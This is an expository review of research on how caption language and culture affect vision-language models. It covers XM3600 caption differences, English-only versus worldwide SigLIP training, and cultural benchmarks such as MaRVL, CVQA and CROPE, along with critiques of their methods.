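One XM3600 photograph shows a row of racing cars in the Porsche Museum in Stuttgart. An English caption reads "A vintage sports car in a showroom with many other vintage sports cars". A Russian one describes a silver Porsche sports car with a red interior at an exhibition. Both are accurate, but if a researcher is probing for the colour red, the image is a negative example under the English caption and a positive one under the Russian. The second English caption doesn't mention red either, so using both wouldn't help. The second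 Russian caption also omits red, so we can't conclude anything about Russian speakers in general from this one image.

*Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (Berger and Ponti, 2024) compares XM3600 captions in 31 languages. Berger and Ponti checked by hand which of 25 broad categories each image shows, then calculated how often captions mention a category when it is visible. Averaged over the languages, captions mentioned animals 69.3% of the time, people 66.0% and jewellery 7.0%. Labels taken from a single caption would therefore miss, on average, about three in ten images of animals and nearly all images of jewellery. The languages differed most on sky, plants and mountains, so labels for background items are the least comparable between languages.

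Berger and Ponti also compared COCO's original English captions with STAIR, captions that Japanese speakers wrote for the same photographs. The Japanese captions mentioned mountains 1.42 times as often. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 test photographs show a mountain, and that English captions mention it in 300 of them and Japanese captions in 426. A probe that detects mountains perfectly would score 80.0% against labels from the English captions and 92.6% against labels from the Japanese ones, even though the model, photographs and activations are the same.

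A probe trained on the English labels would also learn when English speakers mention mountains, which may depend on how large or central the mountain is. If the probe then does worse on Japanese labels, the lower score could look like a difference in how the model encodes the two languages.

Differences in naming have a similar effect. Buettner and colleagues found that the English COCO captions use "furniture" 4.2 times as often as the Japanese ones, while the Japanese captions mention bread 2.8 times as often, partly because they describe some sandwiches as bread with meat. A keyword search for "sandwich" would miss those images. Even Visual Genome's detailed lists have gaps. Ye and colleagues found a photograph whose captions mention an umbrella and rain, although its list includes neither.

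### Culture, grammar, translation or habit

Ye and colleagues based their hypothesis on cross-cultural psychology. In a 2001 experiment, Takahiko Masuda and Richard Nisbett showed animated underwater scenes to Japanese and American participants and asked them to describe the scenes. The Japanese participants said more about the surroundings and relationships between things than the Americans did. Psychologists call this a holistic style, as opposed to an analytic one that concentrates on the main objects. Berger and Ponti cite a later study that replicated the result with Japanese and Canadian participants.

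The caption data fit this theory only in part. It would predict the large variation in how often captions mention sky and mountains. In the COCO comparison, however, the category with the highest rate in Japanese captions relative to English ones was clothing, at 2.09 times, and clothing is usually a detail of the main subject. English captions more often mentioned buildings, furniture and bodies of water, which are often part of the background.

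Sabir, Azinovič and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models*, looked for the two styles in VLM output. They had GPT-4o classify a caption as holistic if it began with the background and analytic if it began with an object. On 5,000 COCO images, 19.8% of GPT-4o's own captions were holistic in English and 28.6% in Japanese. Sabir and colleagues interpret such differences as a sign that models reproduce cultural habits from their training data.

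Their translation experiment suggests that grammar explains the difference instead. Of COCO's human-written English captions, 12.3% were classified as holistic. After machine translation into Japanese, 27.5% were, the same share as among captions originally written in Japanese. Translation doesn't change what the writer noticed, but Japanese normally puts a phrase like "on the sofa" before the word for the cat lying there. Word order alone can therefore produce the whole difference. The classifier was also unreliable. It labelled 29.0% of a sample of GPT-4o's Japanese captions as holistic, while three native speakers put the figure at 17.8%.

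Word order can't explain the results of Ye and colleagues, who counted objects regardless of their position in the caption. Other features of grammar could still affect the results, especially for relations. Ye and colleagues note that Russian speakers must specify more about how something moves than English speakers, who can just say "go".

Translation errors are another possible cause, since one object translated in two ways may count as two. Ye and colleagues merged similar terms to prevent this. They also asked 15 native speakers to rate the translations, and the average score was 4.68 out of 5. However, the rated captions all came from LLaVA or Vertex, and human captions may be harder to translate.

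The researchers also trained a simple classifier to identify a caption's original language from a vector of its English translation. It was right 16.4% of the time, barely above the 14.3% expected from guessing. They conclude that traces of translation don't explain their results. But consistent differences in what speakers mention should also have helped the classifier. Its low accuracy suggests either that these differences are too subtle to detect in single captions or that the vectors don't capture them. If the vectors don't capture these differences, they may not capture traces of translation either.

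The habits of individual annotators are harder to rule out as a cause of these differences. Berger and Ponti say XM3600 had only two annotators per language. Thapliyal and colleagues say two people captioned each image, so the pool may have been larger, but they don't give its size. If the pool was small, one person who always mentions colours could change the results for a whole language. The fine-tuning test has the same weakness, because its training and test captions came from the same pool.

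Some evidence suggests that a language's score depends on who or what writes the captions. Among the human captions, the Japanese sets contained the most objects of the seven languages (3.41, against 2.59 for English). Among the Vertex captions, they contained the fewest (3.13, against 3.65 for English). If the Japanese language itself made people mention more objects, we would expect Vertex's Japanese captions to mention more too, unless Google trained the service on translated English.

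The COCO comparison largely avoids the problem of individual habits, since about 2,100 people wrote the Japanese captions. But the English annotators were told to leave out unimportant details, which might well include a shirt, and the Japanese annotators had no such rule. XM3600 gave everyone the same instructions, and its gap for clothing was even larger, with the Japanese rate 3.78 times the English rate. The clothing difference is probably real, because neither individual habits nor instructions can easily explain why it appears in both datasets.

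Researchers cannot separate the effects of language and culture with these data. Berger and Ponti found that captions in languages spoken near each other tend to mention similar things (a correlation of 0.34), as do captions in languages from the same family (0.26), but neighbouring languages are often related and their speakers share much else. The photographs also matter, since captions in all 31 languages mentioned more things in pictures taken in Japan than in pictures from English-speaking regions. Researchers could isolate the effect of language by asking the same bilingual people to caption a set of images in both of their languages. They could isolate the effect of culture by comparing speakers of one language in different countries, such as English speakers in India and the United States.

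## English-only and worldwide training data compared

A skewed training corpus doesn't necessarily produce a skewed model. The most direct test is to train models that differ only in their data, which is too expensive for most research groups. Pouget, Beyer and colleagues (2024) did this in *No Filter* with a small version of Google's SigLIP. They trained every model on 10 billion image-text pairs from WebLI, Google's private collection of images and captions from the public web, so that no model had an advantage in computing power.

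The researchers prepared three versions of the data. The English-only version keeps only pairs with English captions, as the developers of CLIP and the original SigLIP did. The worldwide version keeps captions in all languages, with minimal filtering. The translated version has the same images as the worldwide one, with every non-English caption run through Google Translate. The researchers trained three models on each version, with different random seeds, to see how much the scores vary by chance.

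The translated version helps separate two effects of switching from English-only to worldwide data. The model is trained on more photographs from other places, but also on text in dozens of languages, which leaves less training in English, the language of most tests. If its score on an English test drops, either change could be the cause. The translated model is trained on the worldwide images with only English text, so comparing it with the English-only model isolates the effect of the images, and comparing it with the untranslated worldwide model isolates the effect of the languages.

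The separation isn't perfect, because the "effect of the images" includes the effect of what people wrote about them, along with any translation errors.

### The ranking depends on the test

Two of the tests are ImageNet and COCO, whose photographs are mostly Western. For ImageNet, the model compares a photograph with the name of every category and picks the most similar name. For COCO, it has to rank the right caption for an image above all the others, or the right image for a caption.

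Pouget and colleagues also used three image sets that other researchers had built to cover more of the world:

- Dollar Street has 38,479 photographs of 289 kinds of household item in 63 countries, with the monthly income of each household. The test uses the 21,536 images whose topics correspond to ImageNet categories.
- GeoDE has 61,940 photographs of 40 kinds of common object. Its makers paid people in Africa, the Americas, Europe, and West, East and Southeast Asia to take them, and checked them by hand.
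- The landmark set is a part of Google Landmarks Dataset v2, with 1,542 photographs of 884 landmarks in 84 countries. The model has to choose the right English name from all 884.

The table gives the average accuracy of the three models trained on each version, in percent.

| Test | English-only | Worldwide | Translated | Translated minus English-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.4 | 66.8 | 68.2 | −2.1 |
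| COCO, image to text | 59.3 | 55.8 | 54.0 | −5.3 |
| COCO, text to image | 42.9 | 38.1 | 37.8 | −5.1 |
| Landmarks | 43.8 | 46.2 | 49.5 | +5.6 |
| Dollar Street | 48.5 | 48.8 | 50.0 | +1.4 |
| GeoDE | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.8 | +1.0 |

The English-only model is the best of the three on ImageNet and COCO and the worst on everything else. A developer who looked only at ImageNet and COCO, as many did, would have chosen English-only data and never noticed the worse results elsewhere. The translated model also gained 1.7 points on MaRVL, a dataset of images of concepts that native speakers of five languages chose.

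The middle column shows how much of each change comes from language. On ImageNet, the worldwide model is 3.6 points behind the English-only one, and translation recovers 1.4 of those points. On landmarks, translation adds 3.3 points to the gain from worldwide images, probably because the untranslated model learned many landmarks under their local names and the test uses English ones. On COCO, translation doesn't help, so the loss seems to come from the images and the content of their captions.

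In the landmark test, the English-only model mistook the Milad Tower in Tehran for the CN Tower in Toronto, and São Paulo's cathedral for the Notre-Dame Basilica in Montreal. But naming a landmark depends largely on having seen it with its name, so this test measures which facts a model has learned more than how well it interprets unfamiliar scenes. Dollar Street comes closer to testing that kind of interpretation, and the gain from worldwide data is much smaller there.

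The Dollar Street average combines very different results for rich and poor homes. The English-only model recognised 62.4% of items in households with the highest incomes (above $1,998 a month) and 29.9% in those with the lowest (up to $200). With translated worldwide data, the gap shrank from 32.5 points to 27.4. Some of the narrowing may reflect lower accuracy for the richest households, since accuracy fell on images from North America and Europe.

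Including images from many regions doesn't guarantee that a test will detect differences between English-only and worldwide training. On XM3600, whose photographs come from 36 language regions, Pouget and colleagues found no statistically significant differences with either English or translated captions, and the English-only model was slightly ahead throughout. They suspect that tourists took most of the dataset's non-Western photographs. Of the 100 photographs from the Arab world, 12 show cars.

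### How large the differences are

Pouget and colleagues report that every difference in the table's last column is statistically significant, meaning it is unlikely to come from the random seeds. Significant differences can still be small. On GeoDE, the error rate fell from 8.2% to 7.2%, which removes about one error in eight. GeoDE is so easy for current models that it can hardly show a bigger gain.

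The researchers also write that both the worldwide and the translated models beat English-only training on all four diverse tests by a significant margin. This claim is too strong for the untranslated model, whose leads of 0.3 points on Dollar Street and 0.2 on GeoDE are smaller than the reported uncertainty in the English-only scores (0.5 and 0.4 points). Worldwide data helped with household objects only when the captions were translated into English.

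Seeds also capture only the variation between training runs, and a different set of photographs could change the scores too. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ images, the standard error from the choice of images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which is about 1.3 percentage points for the landmark test. The gain of 5.6 points is safe by that measure, but differences of one or two points on landmarks need more caution.

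### Predicting where a photograph was taken

The largest differences appeared in a test that Pouget and colleagues introduced themselves, which they call few-shot geo-localisation. They train a linear probe on the image network's vectors to predict the country or region of each photograph from only 5, 10 or 25 examples per place. The probe minimises squared error with a penalty on large weights, so its weights have an exact solution:

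$$W = (X^{\top}X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}Y$$

Each row of $X$ is one image's vector, $Y$ records where each image comes from, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The calculation doesn't use the text half of the model.

Each cell in the next table gives the accuracy for the English-only model and then for the translated one, in percent.

| What the probe predicts | 5 examples | 10 examples | 25 examples |
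|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street, country | 11.3 → 12.8 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 24.4 → 29.2 |
| XM3600, country | 14.4 → 19.2 | 18.6 → 26.0 | 26.0 → 33.9 |
| GeoDE, country | 12.7 → 19.9 | 16.4 → 26.2 | 23.2 → 36.5 |
| GeoDE, region | 28.2 → 34.5 | 32.0 → 41.1 | 38.9 → 50.4 |

The untranslated worldwide model did about as well as the translated one (37.1% against 36.5% for GeoDE countries with 25 examples), so the language of the captions made little difference to how much the image network encodes about location. This is good evidence that the training images, together with what their captions describe, change what a linear probe can find in a model. A researcher who probed only the English-only SigLIP for location would underestimate what the same architecture can encode.

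It is less clear whether the probe measures cultural understanding, as Pouget and colleagues propose. A probe could identify a kitchen as Nigerian from the shape of the sockets or the writing on a packet of rice, even if the model can't recognise what the people are cooking. On the same dataset, GeoDE, the translated model was 13.3 points better at predicting the country and 1.0 point better at recognising the object.

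A low location score isn't necessarily a fault either. A model that recognised stoves everywhere by discarding the details that vary between countries would score badly on this probe. The English-only model does encode some country-specific information, though the probe needs more examples to find it: accuracy on GeoDE countries nearly doubled between 5 and 25 examples. This is evidence against Pouget and colleagues' conclusion that models without diverse training data "fail to learn features that capture country- or region-specific information".

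The way GeoDE was divided may also be flawed. The training set is the first 20,000 photographs after shuffling, so pictures by the same person may be in both the training and the test data. The probe could then have learned to recognise particular homes or cameras. That would inflate the scores of all the models, though there's no obvious reason it would favour one of them.

### Worldwide training followed by English

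Pouget and colleagues recommend training on translated worldwide data and then briefly fine-tuning on English-only data to get the benefits of both. With English-only data for the last sixth of training, the model scored 70.3% on ImageNet, practically the same as the English-only model. It scored 45.9% on landmarks, 2.1 points better than the English-only model. This improvement is less than half of the 5.6-point gain from training on worldwide data throughout.

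Mixing the two kinds of data from the start worked at least as well. A mixture with five parts English-only data to one part translated data scored 70.3% on ImageNet and 46.4% on landmarks. With equal parts, the scores were 69.7% and 48.3%, which seems a better tradeoff for anyone who can accept a slightly lower ImageNet score. The main advantage of fine-tuning is that a developer who already has a worldwide model can often adapt it with less than a tenth of the computing power needed to train a new one.

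Pouget and colleagues don't report how much these results vary between seeds, and the figures look noisy. When they raised the share of translated data in the mixture from one sixth to one third, the landmark score fell from 46.4% to 46.0%. The modest benefit of worldwide pretraining is probably real, since all five fine-tuned models beat the English-only average on landmarks, but its size is uncertain.

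The order of the data mattered less than the paper suggests. According to the paper, models that start on English data stay behind on the diverse tests even after fine-tuning on worldwide data. On landmarks, however, a model that switched to translated data for the last third of its training reached 49.2%, almost the same as the 49.5% for a model trained on translated data throughout. Comparisons of probing results between models therefore need to account for what each model trained on last, as well as its whole corpus.

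### The cost to English performance since 2024

These experiments used small models that Google has since replaced. In newer work, the trade-off between English and worldwide performance is weaker but still present.

Another study, *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (Nguyen, Wallingford and colleagues, 2024), found no conflict. It started with 128 million unfiltered image-text pairs from the web, about a third of them in English. Developers usually filter such data by having a model score how well each caption fits its image and keeping the best pairs. The scoring models favour English, so this step removes most pairs in other languages. Nguyen and colleagues translated all the captions into English before filtering, and pairs originally captioned in other languages then made up the majority of the best-scoring data.

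A CLIP model trained on the translated and refiltered data scored 32.9% on ImageNet, compared with 31.6% for the usual filtering and 28.3% for English captions only. On GeoDE's worst region, it scored 70.9%, compared with 68.8% for the usual filtering. Translating the captions without filtering again lowered both scores, so the gain came from selecting different images. In a comparison that kept the same share of the data before and after translation, accuracy on GeoDE improved most for Africa (5.5 points). This surprised the researchers, because few of the added captions were in African languages.

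The amount of data probably explains much of the disagreement with Pouget and colleagues. After filtering, Nguyen and colleagues had only 16 million English pairs, so adding good pairs from other languages helped. WebLI has billions of pairs, and a model with plenty of English data has less to gain from more variety on Western tests. Filtering may also matter. When Pouget and colleagues repeated their comparison on quality-filtered data, the loss on ImageNet shrank from 2.1 points to 0.6, although the loss on COCO remained.

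Google followed the advice to mix the data when it built SigLIP 2, which researchers now often probe. It took 90% of the training pairs from English web pages and 10% from pages in other languages (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, *SigLIP 2*, 2025). The large version scores 82.5% on ImageNet, compared with 80.5% for the original SigLIP of the same size, and it also does better on COCO. But Google also changed the training method, so the improvement can't be credited to the data.

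Compared with mSigLIP, an earlier version of SigLIP trained on multilingual data, SigLIP 2 still shows a conflict between ImageNet accuracy and multilingual retrieval. It is more accurate on ImageNet (83.4% against 80.8%), but across the languages of XM3600 it finds the right caption for 57.5% of images, against 62.8% for mSigLIP.

Meta went further towards worldwide data with MetaCLIP 2, which it trained on about 5 billion image-text pairs, some 2 billion of them English. Its developers' slides show that models up to ViT-L/14 in size still did worse on English tests when trained on worldwide data than when trained on English data alone. The next size up, ViT-H/14, did not do worse, and *Meta CLIP 2* reports that it beat its English-only counterpart on ImageNet by 0.8 points.

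The larger model also trained on 2.3 times as many pairs as the English-only one. About two fifths of the data is English, so the larger model trained on nearly as much English as the English-only one, plus the other languages. Worldwide data therefore need not harm English performance if a developer can pay for a larger model and longer training. Developers with a fixed budget still face the choice that Pouget and colleagues described.

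### Whether more data helps elsewhere

A bigger corpus should include more rare things, such as regional dishes and small-town landmarks, even if the proportions stay the same. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), using WebLI-100B, a set of 100 billion image-text pairs that they did not filter by language or quality. They compared it with random subsets of 10 billion and 1 billion pairs. Every model was trained on 100 billion examples in total, so training on the 10-billion subset used each pair ten times.

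Going from 10 to 100 billion image-text pairs made no significant difference on tests such as ImageNet and COCO. Wang and colleagues did find a significant gain on tests of cultural diversity, and conclude that data on this scale is vital for inclusive models. But they combined tests of predicting where a photograph was taken with tests of recognising what it showed, and most of the gain came from the first kind. Averaged over their three model sizes, accuracy at predicting the location of Dollar Street and GeoDE images rose by 3.6 points. Accuracy at recognising household items, common objects and landmarks rose by only 0.5 points, and fell in two of the nine comparisons.

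SigLIP 2 shows a similar pattern. In the large version, accuracy at predicting GeoDE countries from ten examples rose from 22.1% to 34.5%, while accuracy on Dollar Street items rose from 52.1% to 55.2%. In a bigger version (So400m/14), the Dollar Street gain was only 0.3 points, and landmark accuracy fell from 74.1% to 65.6%. Tschannen and colleagues don't explain the drop, but it means the landmark result from *No Filter* can't be assumed to hold for every model.

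The gap between rich and poor households has hardly changed. It is 31.1 points in the large SigLIP 2, compared with 32.0 in its predecessor. In the largest model Wang and colleagues trained, it was 33.0 points with 10 billion pairs and 32.1 with 100 billion.

Filtering can also undo some of the benefit of a large corpus. Wang and colleagues used CLIP to select the 5 billion English pairs whose captions fit their images best, and compared them with a random English sample of the same size. Training on the selected data gave better results on Western tests and worse results on tests of cultural diversity. A filter they trained on multilingual data had the same drawback.

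Lower-resource languages gained more than others from the larger corpus, but started from much lower accuracy. In the largest model, average accuracy at matching XM3600 images and captions rose from 26.3% to 29.1% in seven such languages, including Swahili, Bengali and Telugu, and from 56.9% to 58.2% in the other languages. Accuracy stayed around 1% in Maori, which makes up only 0.001% of the data, or about a million pairs. When Wang and colleagues raised each of the seven languages to 1% of the training data, their results improved considerably, while results in the other languages got slightly worse.

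Larger models don't solve this problem by themselves. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) compares the image regions that multilingual CLIP models select for the same prompt in English and in another language. On a scale where 1 means identical regions, agreement with English was lower for lower-resource languages than for higher-resource ones, by 0.114 in the smaller model and 0.143 in the larger one. MetaCLIP 2 also does worse in lower-resource languages, despite its worldwide training data. *Where Do Multilingual Vision-Language Encoders Fail on Low-Resource Languages?* reports that the model finds the right caption for 79.8% of images in higher-resource languages but only 44.1% in five lower-resource ones.

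## A reasoning test built from concepts chosen by native speakers

A model may do worse in Swahili than in English because of the language or because of the pictures that go with it. A translated test with Western photographs can measure only the effect of the language. *Visually Grounded Reasoning across Languages and Cultures* (Liu, Bugliarello and colleagues, 2021) introduces MaRVL, a test that changes both the language and the pictures. It covers Indonesian, Mandarin, Swahili, Tamil and Turkish. The model sees two photographs and a statement, and has to decide whether the statement is true of the pair. Pouget and colleagues used MaRVL's images to compare training data.

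The task comes from NLVR2, an English test from 2019. NLVR2's concepts come from ImageNet, and its pictures were found on Google Images with English queries. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet, a database of English words, and 147 of the 1,000 most used categories are kinds of dog. Liu and colleagues matched the categories to Wikipedia pages and found that most have a page in 30 languages or fewer. Many are also more specific than everyday speech, such as "Blenheim spaniel" where most people would say "dog". The natural level of detail also varies between communities. English speakers called a koto an "instrument", while Japanese speakers would probably use its name. Translating ImageNet's list would therefore not make it suitable for other languages.

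### From a concept to a statement

Liu and colleagues started with 18 broad subject areas, such as musical instruments, from a dictionary project that covers languages around the world. For each language, five native speakers named 5 to 10 concepts per area that are common or representative among its speakers. The researchers kept the five most popular concepts in each area, leaving out any that only one person had named.

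One of the Tamil concepts is jallikattu, a bull-taming sport. Native speakers looked for 12 photographs of each concept online, and the researchers dropped any concept with fewer than eight usable ones. They then picked eight of the jallikattu photographs at random and sorted them into four pairs. A professional translator wrote a statement in Tamil that in one of the photos, more than two players in yellow shirts are taming a bull. This is true of two pairs and false of the other two. Other native speakers labelled whether the statement was true of each pair without seeing the translator's answers, and the translator revised any statement that caused disagreement.

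Since every statement is true of half its pairs, a model that ignores the pictures can't beat 50%, as it can on VALSE's spatial questions. The setting doesn't help either, because both pictures in a pair show jallikattu. The model doesn't need to know the sport's name, but it has to count people in yellow shirts in a kind of scene it may rarely have seen, so MaRVL mostly tests ordinary reasoning about unfamiliar pictures.

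The finished set has 5,670 examples. About a fifth of its concepts, including dosa and Turkish oil wrestling, are missing from WordNet. When new validators labelled a sample, they agreed with the answer key 96.0% of the time on average.

The protocol depends heavily on who took part. Only two to four people wrote the statements in each language. Almost all of them lived in countries where people speak the five languages, but most workers hired through the other platform, Prolific, lived in North America and Western Europe. Many of the people who chose the concepts or pictures were therefore probably emigrants, whose idea of what is common in their home countries may be out of date.

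### Separating the language from the pictures

Liu and colleagues tested two multilingual models, mUNITER and xUNITER, after fine-tuning them on NLVR2's English training data. The models scored 73.2% and 72.8% on NLVR2 but averaged only 54.0% and 56.1% on MaRVL. They classified every pair correctly for 5.7% and 7.3% of statements. Random guessing would get all four pairs right $(1/2)^4$, or 6.25%, of the time.

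Machine-translating the statements into English raised the averages to 63.5% and 64.4%, which recovers about half of the loss. To check whether translation errors explained the other half, the researchers had the Mandarin statements translated by hand. They also had 250 NLVR2 statements translated into Mandarin. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Source of pictures and statements | Language used | mUNITER | xUNITER |
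|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 sample | English (original) | 72.2 | 73.0 |
| NLVR2 sample | Mandarin | 56.2 | 57.1 |
| MaRVL, Mandarin part | English | 61.3 | 64.4 |
| MaRVL, Mandarin part | Mandarin (original) | 56.8 | 55.0 |

On the NLVR2 sample, switching from English to Mandarin lowered each model's score by about 16 points. With English statements, switching from NLVR2 to MaRVL lowered the two models' scores by 10.9 and 8.6 points. With Mandarin statements, the same switch made almost no difference because both models were already scoring close to chance. Someone who compared the two sets only in Mandarin might have concluded that the pictures' origin doesn't matter.

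The effect of language is well isolated, since the pictures and the content of the statements stay the same. The effect of the pictures is less certain. MaRVL also has different writers from NLVR2, its statements may be harder, and the models were trained on NLVR2, so their scores might have dropped on a new set of American photographs too. A sixth part of MaRVL, in English and built by the same protocol, would have shown how much of the drop in scores comes from unfamiliar concepts.

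### MaRVL scores since 2021

The 2021 scores are out of date. *Exploring Visual Culture Awareness in GPT-4V* (Cao, Li and colleagues, early 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4V averaged about 67% on MaRVL, with 71.8% in Mandarin and 63.0% in Tamil. Cao, Li and colleagues warned that the model might have seen MaRVL in training, a concern that applies to every later model.

By August 2025, a much smaller open model, CulturalPangea, had passed it. Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, trained the model on millions of questions about people, places and objects from 42 countries. It averaged 80.3% over MaRVL's five languages, with 74.6% in Swahili and 73.2% in Tamil, and scored 89.0% in English. The gap between English and the other languages had roughly halved since 2021. The cultural training contributed little to this, because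 Pangea, the multilingual model they started from, already averaged 78.7%.

Cao and colleagues also criticised the test itself. Some concepts, such as carrots, aren't specific to any culture, and many statements merely describe differences between the pictures. One says only that neither dining room has anyone in it. That is a fair complaint about a test of cultural knowledge, but plain statements about local photographs are an advantage for a researcher who wants to know whether a finding about counting or spatial relations holds in other places.

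### Labels for country, language and concept

MaRVL labels its data only by language. *CVQA* (Romero, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) labels each question with both a country and a language, giving 39 combinations from 30 countries and 31 languages. Researchers can compare Spanish questions from Mexico with Spanish questions from Spain, or Indonesian with Javanese within Indonesia. People familiar with each culture chose the pictures, preferably their own photographs, and wrote 10,374 multiple-choice questions in the local language and in English. Other researchers have since used CVQA to look for neurons that respond to particular cultures.

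Each question exists in two languages, so the effect of language is easy to measure. LLaVA-1.5 answered 49.6% correctly in English and 35.5% in the local languages; guessing would give 25%. GPT-4o scored 75.4% in English and 74.3% in the local languages. Language therefore made little difference to GPT-4o's average score, and most of its errors had some other cause, such as missing local knowledge.

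Newer models haven't clearly improved on that. *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists* (2025) reports a score of 74.7% for GPT-5 and compares it with 48.7% for InstructBLIP, an older model, as the best earlier result. The comparison omits GPT-4o. GPT-4o's prompt named the country, unlike GPT-5's, but Romero and colleagues found that naming it made little difference to the open models.

Comparisons between countries need more caution. With English questions, LLaVA-1.5 scored 60.7% on Brazil and 40% on Mongolia. The gap could reflect differences in the model's knowledge of each country, but Romero and colleagues point out that some teams wrote simple naming questions while others wrote questions that required deeper knowledge. CVQA also has no comparable set of questions from an English-speaking culture, so it can't be used to measure how far scores for the other countries fall below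 scores for an English-speaking one.

Bhatia, Ravi and colleagues (2024), in *From Local Concepts to Universals*, divided their test by type of concept. The test is called GlobalRG. One part covers 20 concepts found in every culture, such as breakfast and weddings, with three pictures of each from 50 countries. A model has to find pictures that match the word, and the researchers score how evenly its top results are spread over countries:

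$$\text{diversity} = -\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i \log p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of results from country $i$, and $m$ is the number of countries among the results. Five pictures split three to two between two countries would score 0.97, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the results cover many countries.

All seven models scored above 0.9 for the variety of countries in their top five results, but the pictures were less varied than those scores suggest. Most of the breakfasts included eggs, sausages or toast, and many brides wore white, whatever the country. Some of those pictures may be accurate, since brides wear white in many places. Even so, a researcher can balance a dataset by country and end up with much the same scene from each.

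The other part of GlobalRG covers concepts that are each specific to one of 15 countries, such as the *molinillo*, a Mexican whisk. The model has to mark where the object is in a picture. Bhatia and colleagues found much better results for North America and Europe than for East and Southeast Asia.

### Cultural concepts tested in English

A model may fail a question in Tamil about a Tamil drum because it processes Tamil poorly or because it lacks information about the drum. *CROPE* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues, 2024) ruled out the first explanation by using only English questions. It took concepts and pictures from MaRVL and a follow-up dataset, and kept the 40 concepts per language whose Wikipedia pages exist in the fewest languages. The page for the thavil, a drum, exists in 11 languages, compared with 267 for "cat".

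CROPE's 1,060 questions ask whether a named thing is in the picture. The right answer is no in about two thirds of them, usually because the picture shows something similar instead, such as a different kind of drum. LLaVA-1.5's F1 score fell from 82.2 on POPE, a test of the same kind for common objects, to 62.3 on CROPE. Llama 3.2's fell from 85.1 to 79.1. GPT-4o, the strongest model, already showed no drop in 2024, scoring 88.7 on POPE and 88.9 on CROPE.

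Unfamiliar concepts may not explain the whole drop in the weaker models. Nikandrou and colleagues chose wrong names that were hard for another VLM to reject. POPE's questions, by contrast, are about objects that often appear together but seldom look alike, such as a fork and a plate. A fairer comparison would include lookalikes from Western cultures, such as a viola and a violin.

They also asked whether a model can learn a concept from context. Before the question, they gave it the concept's Wikipedia summary, an example picture or both. Most of the open models did worse with this help, and the summary made them answer "yes" more often. The information was useful to people who mostly didn't know the concepts. Their F1 score was 73.1 with the summary, 74.5 with the picture and 80.9 with both.

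When the wrong name was obviously wrong, such as a drink for a picture of an animal, the summary helped most models or did little harm. The models could evidently read the summary but had trouble using it to tell similar things apart. The experiment used only open models with at most 11 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to today's larger models.

### The object or the scenery around it

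A model that names the right country for a dish may be relying on the background rather than the dish itself. In *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, Irawan, Hanif and colleagues tested this by adding a flag, a landmark or both from another country to pictures of 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments from 57 countries. In one version they pasted small images of these into the corners, and in the other they used an image generator to work them into the scene. The model had to name the item and the country it originally came from.

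Accuracy fell by an average of 8.4% with pasted images and 17.3% with generated ones. Among the pasted images, flags lowered it by up to 18.4% and landmarks by up to 6.9%. The researchers also calculated how often a wrong answer named the country of the added flag or landmark:

$$D_L = P(\text{country of the added cue} \mid \text{wrong answer})$$

Less accurate models tended to have a higher $D_L$ (a correlation of −0.76), so they relied more on the scenery when they made mistakes.

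A flag is close to a written label, and in ordinary photographs it is often good evidence of the country. The drop therefore shows that the models gave the flag too much weight, but doesn't prove that they failed to recognise the dish. *World in a Frame* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) used subtler cues. It placed 247 foods from 30 countries on a plain white background, and then in front of streets and landmarks from five continents. The streets and landmarks lowered accuracy in naming the country by up to 14 percentage points, much more than adding a second dish from another country did. Accuracy in naming the food fell less.

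Damage from image editing might explain some of the errors in both studies, but it wouldn't push answers towards one particular country. Kim and colleagues found that when they added a second food or a background, an average of 15% of answers moved to the addition's country of origin and another 12% to a different country on the same continent. So models do use the scenery, and both tests that show objects in their usual surroundings and linear probes trained on such pictures overstate how well models recognise the objects.

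### Whether a country can stand for a culture

The main objection to all these tests is that a country or a language is a poor stand-in for a culture. Nigeria has hundreds of languages, and what people in one city eat and wear may differ by age, religion and class. MaRVL's Swahili speakers probably lived in more than one country, since its statement writers included people in Tanzania, Kenya and Somalia.

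Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, add that most tests reduce culture to naming objects. In one of their examples, the CVQA questions about a picture of a rice cake from the Philippines cover its name and when people usually sell it, but not who makes it or whether it has religious meaning. The same gesture can also have different meanings in different places. A circle made with thumb and forefinger means "OK" in the United States but is offensive in Turkey and Brazil. Yadav and colleagues want members of a community to decide what a test should cover, and want tests to allow for change over time.

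*NORMVIZ* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond naming objects and tests social norms in 16 countries. Each item is a pair of pictures that differ in one detail, such as a gift plate with four fish or three. Four is offensive in Japan because the word for it sounds like the word for "death". The model has to classify each picture as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral, and scores only if it gets both right. Gemini 3 Flash got 25.3% of pairs right and GPT-5.2 got 22.7%, compared with about 11% for random guessing.

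Yerukola and colleagues conclude that reasoning about norms is a bigger obstacle than seeing the detail. Their results suggest that both matter, because GPT-5.2's score doubled to 45.3% when they replaced the pictures with written descriptions. Training also raised the score of a model with only 4 billion parameters from 14.9% to 27.7%, above that of Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the low scores may therefore come from unfamiliarity with the test's boundary between "meaningful" and "neutral". About 93% of the pictures are AI-generated or AI-edited, so the scores may not carry over to real photographs.

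The benchmarks' creators largely accept the objection about countries. Romero and colleagues call CVQA a proxy that misses differences between cities and age groups, and Nikandrou and colleagues acknowledge that recruiting people by native language can overlook minorities. Yerukola and colleagues offer more of a defence, arguing that a country is a "meaningful proxy" because its people share a history and lived experience, and a practical way to label data.

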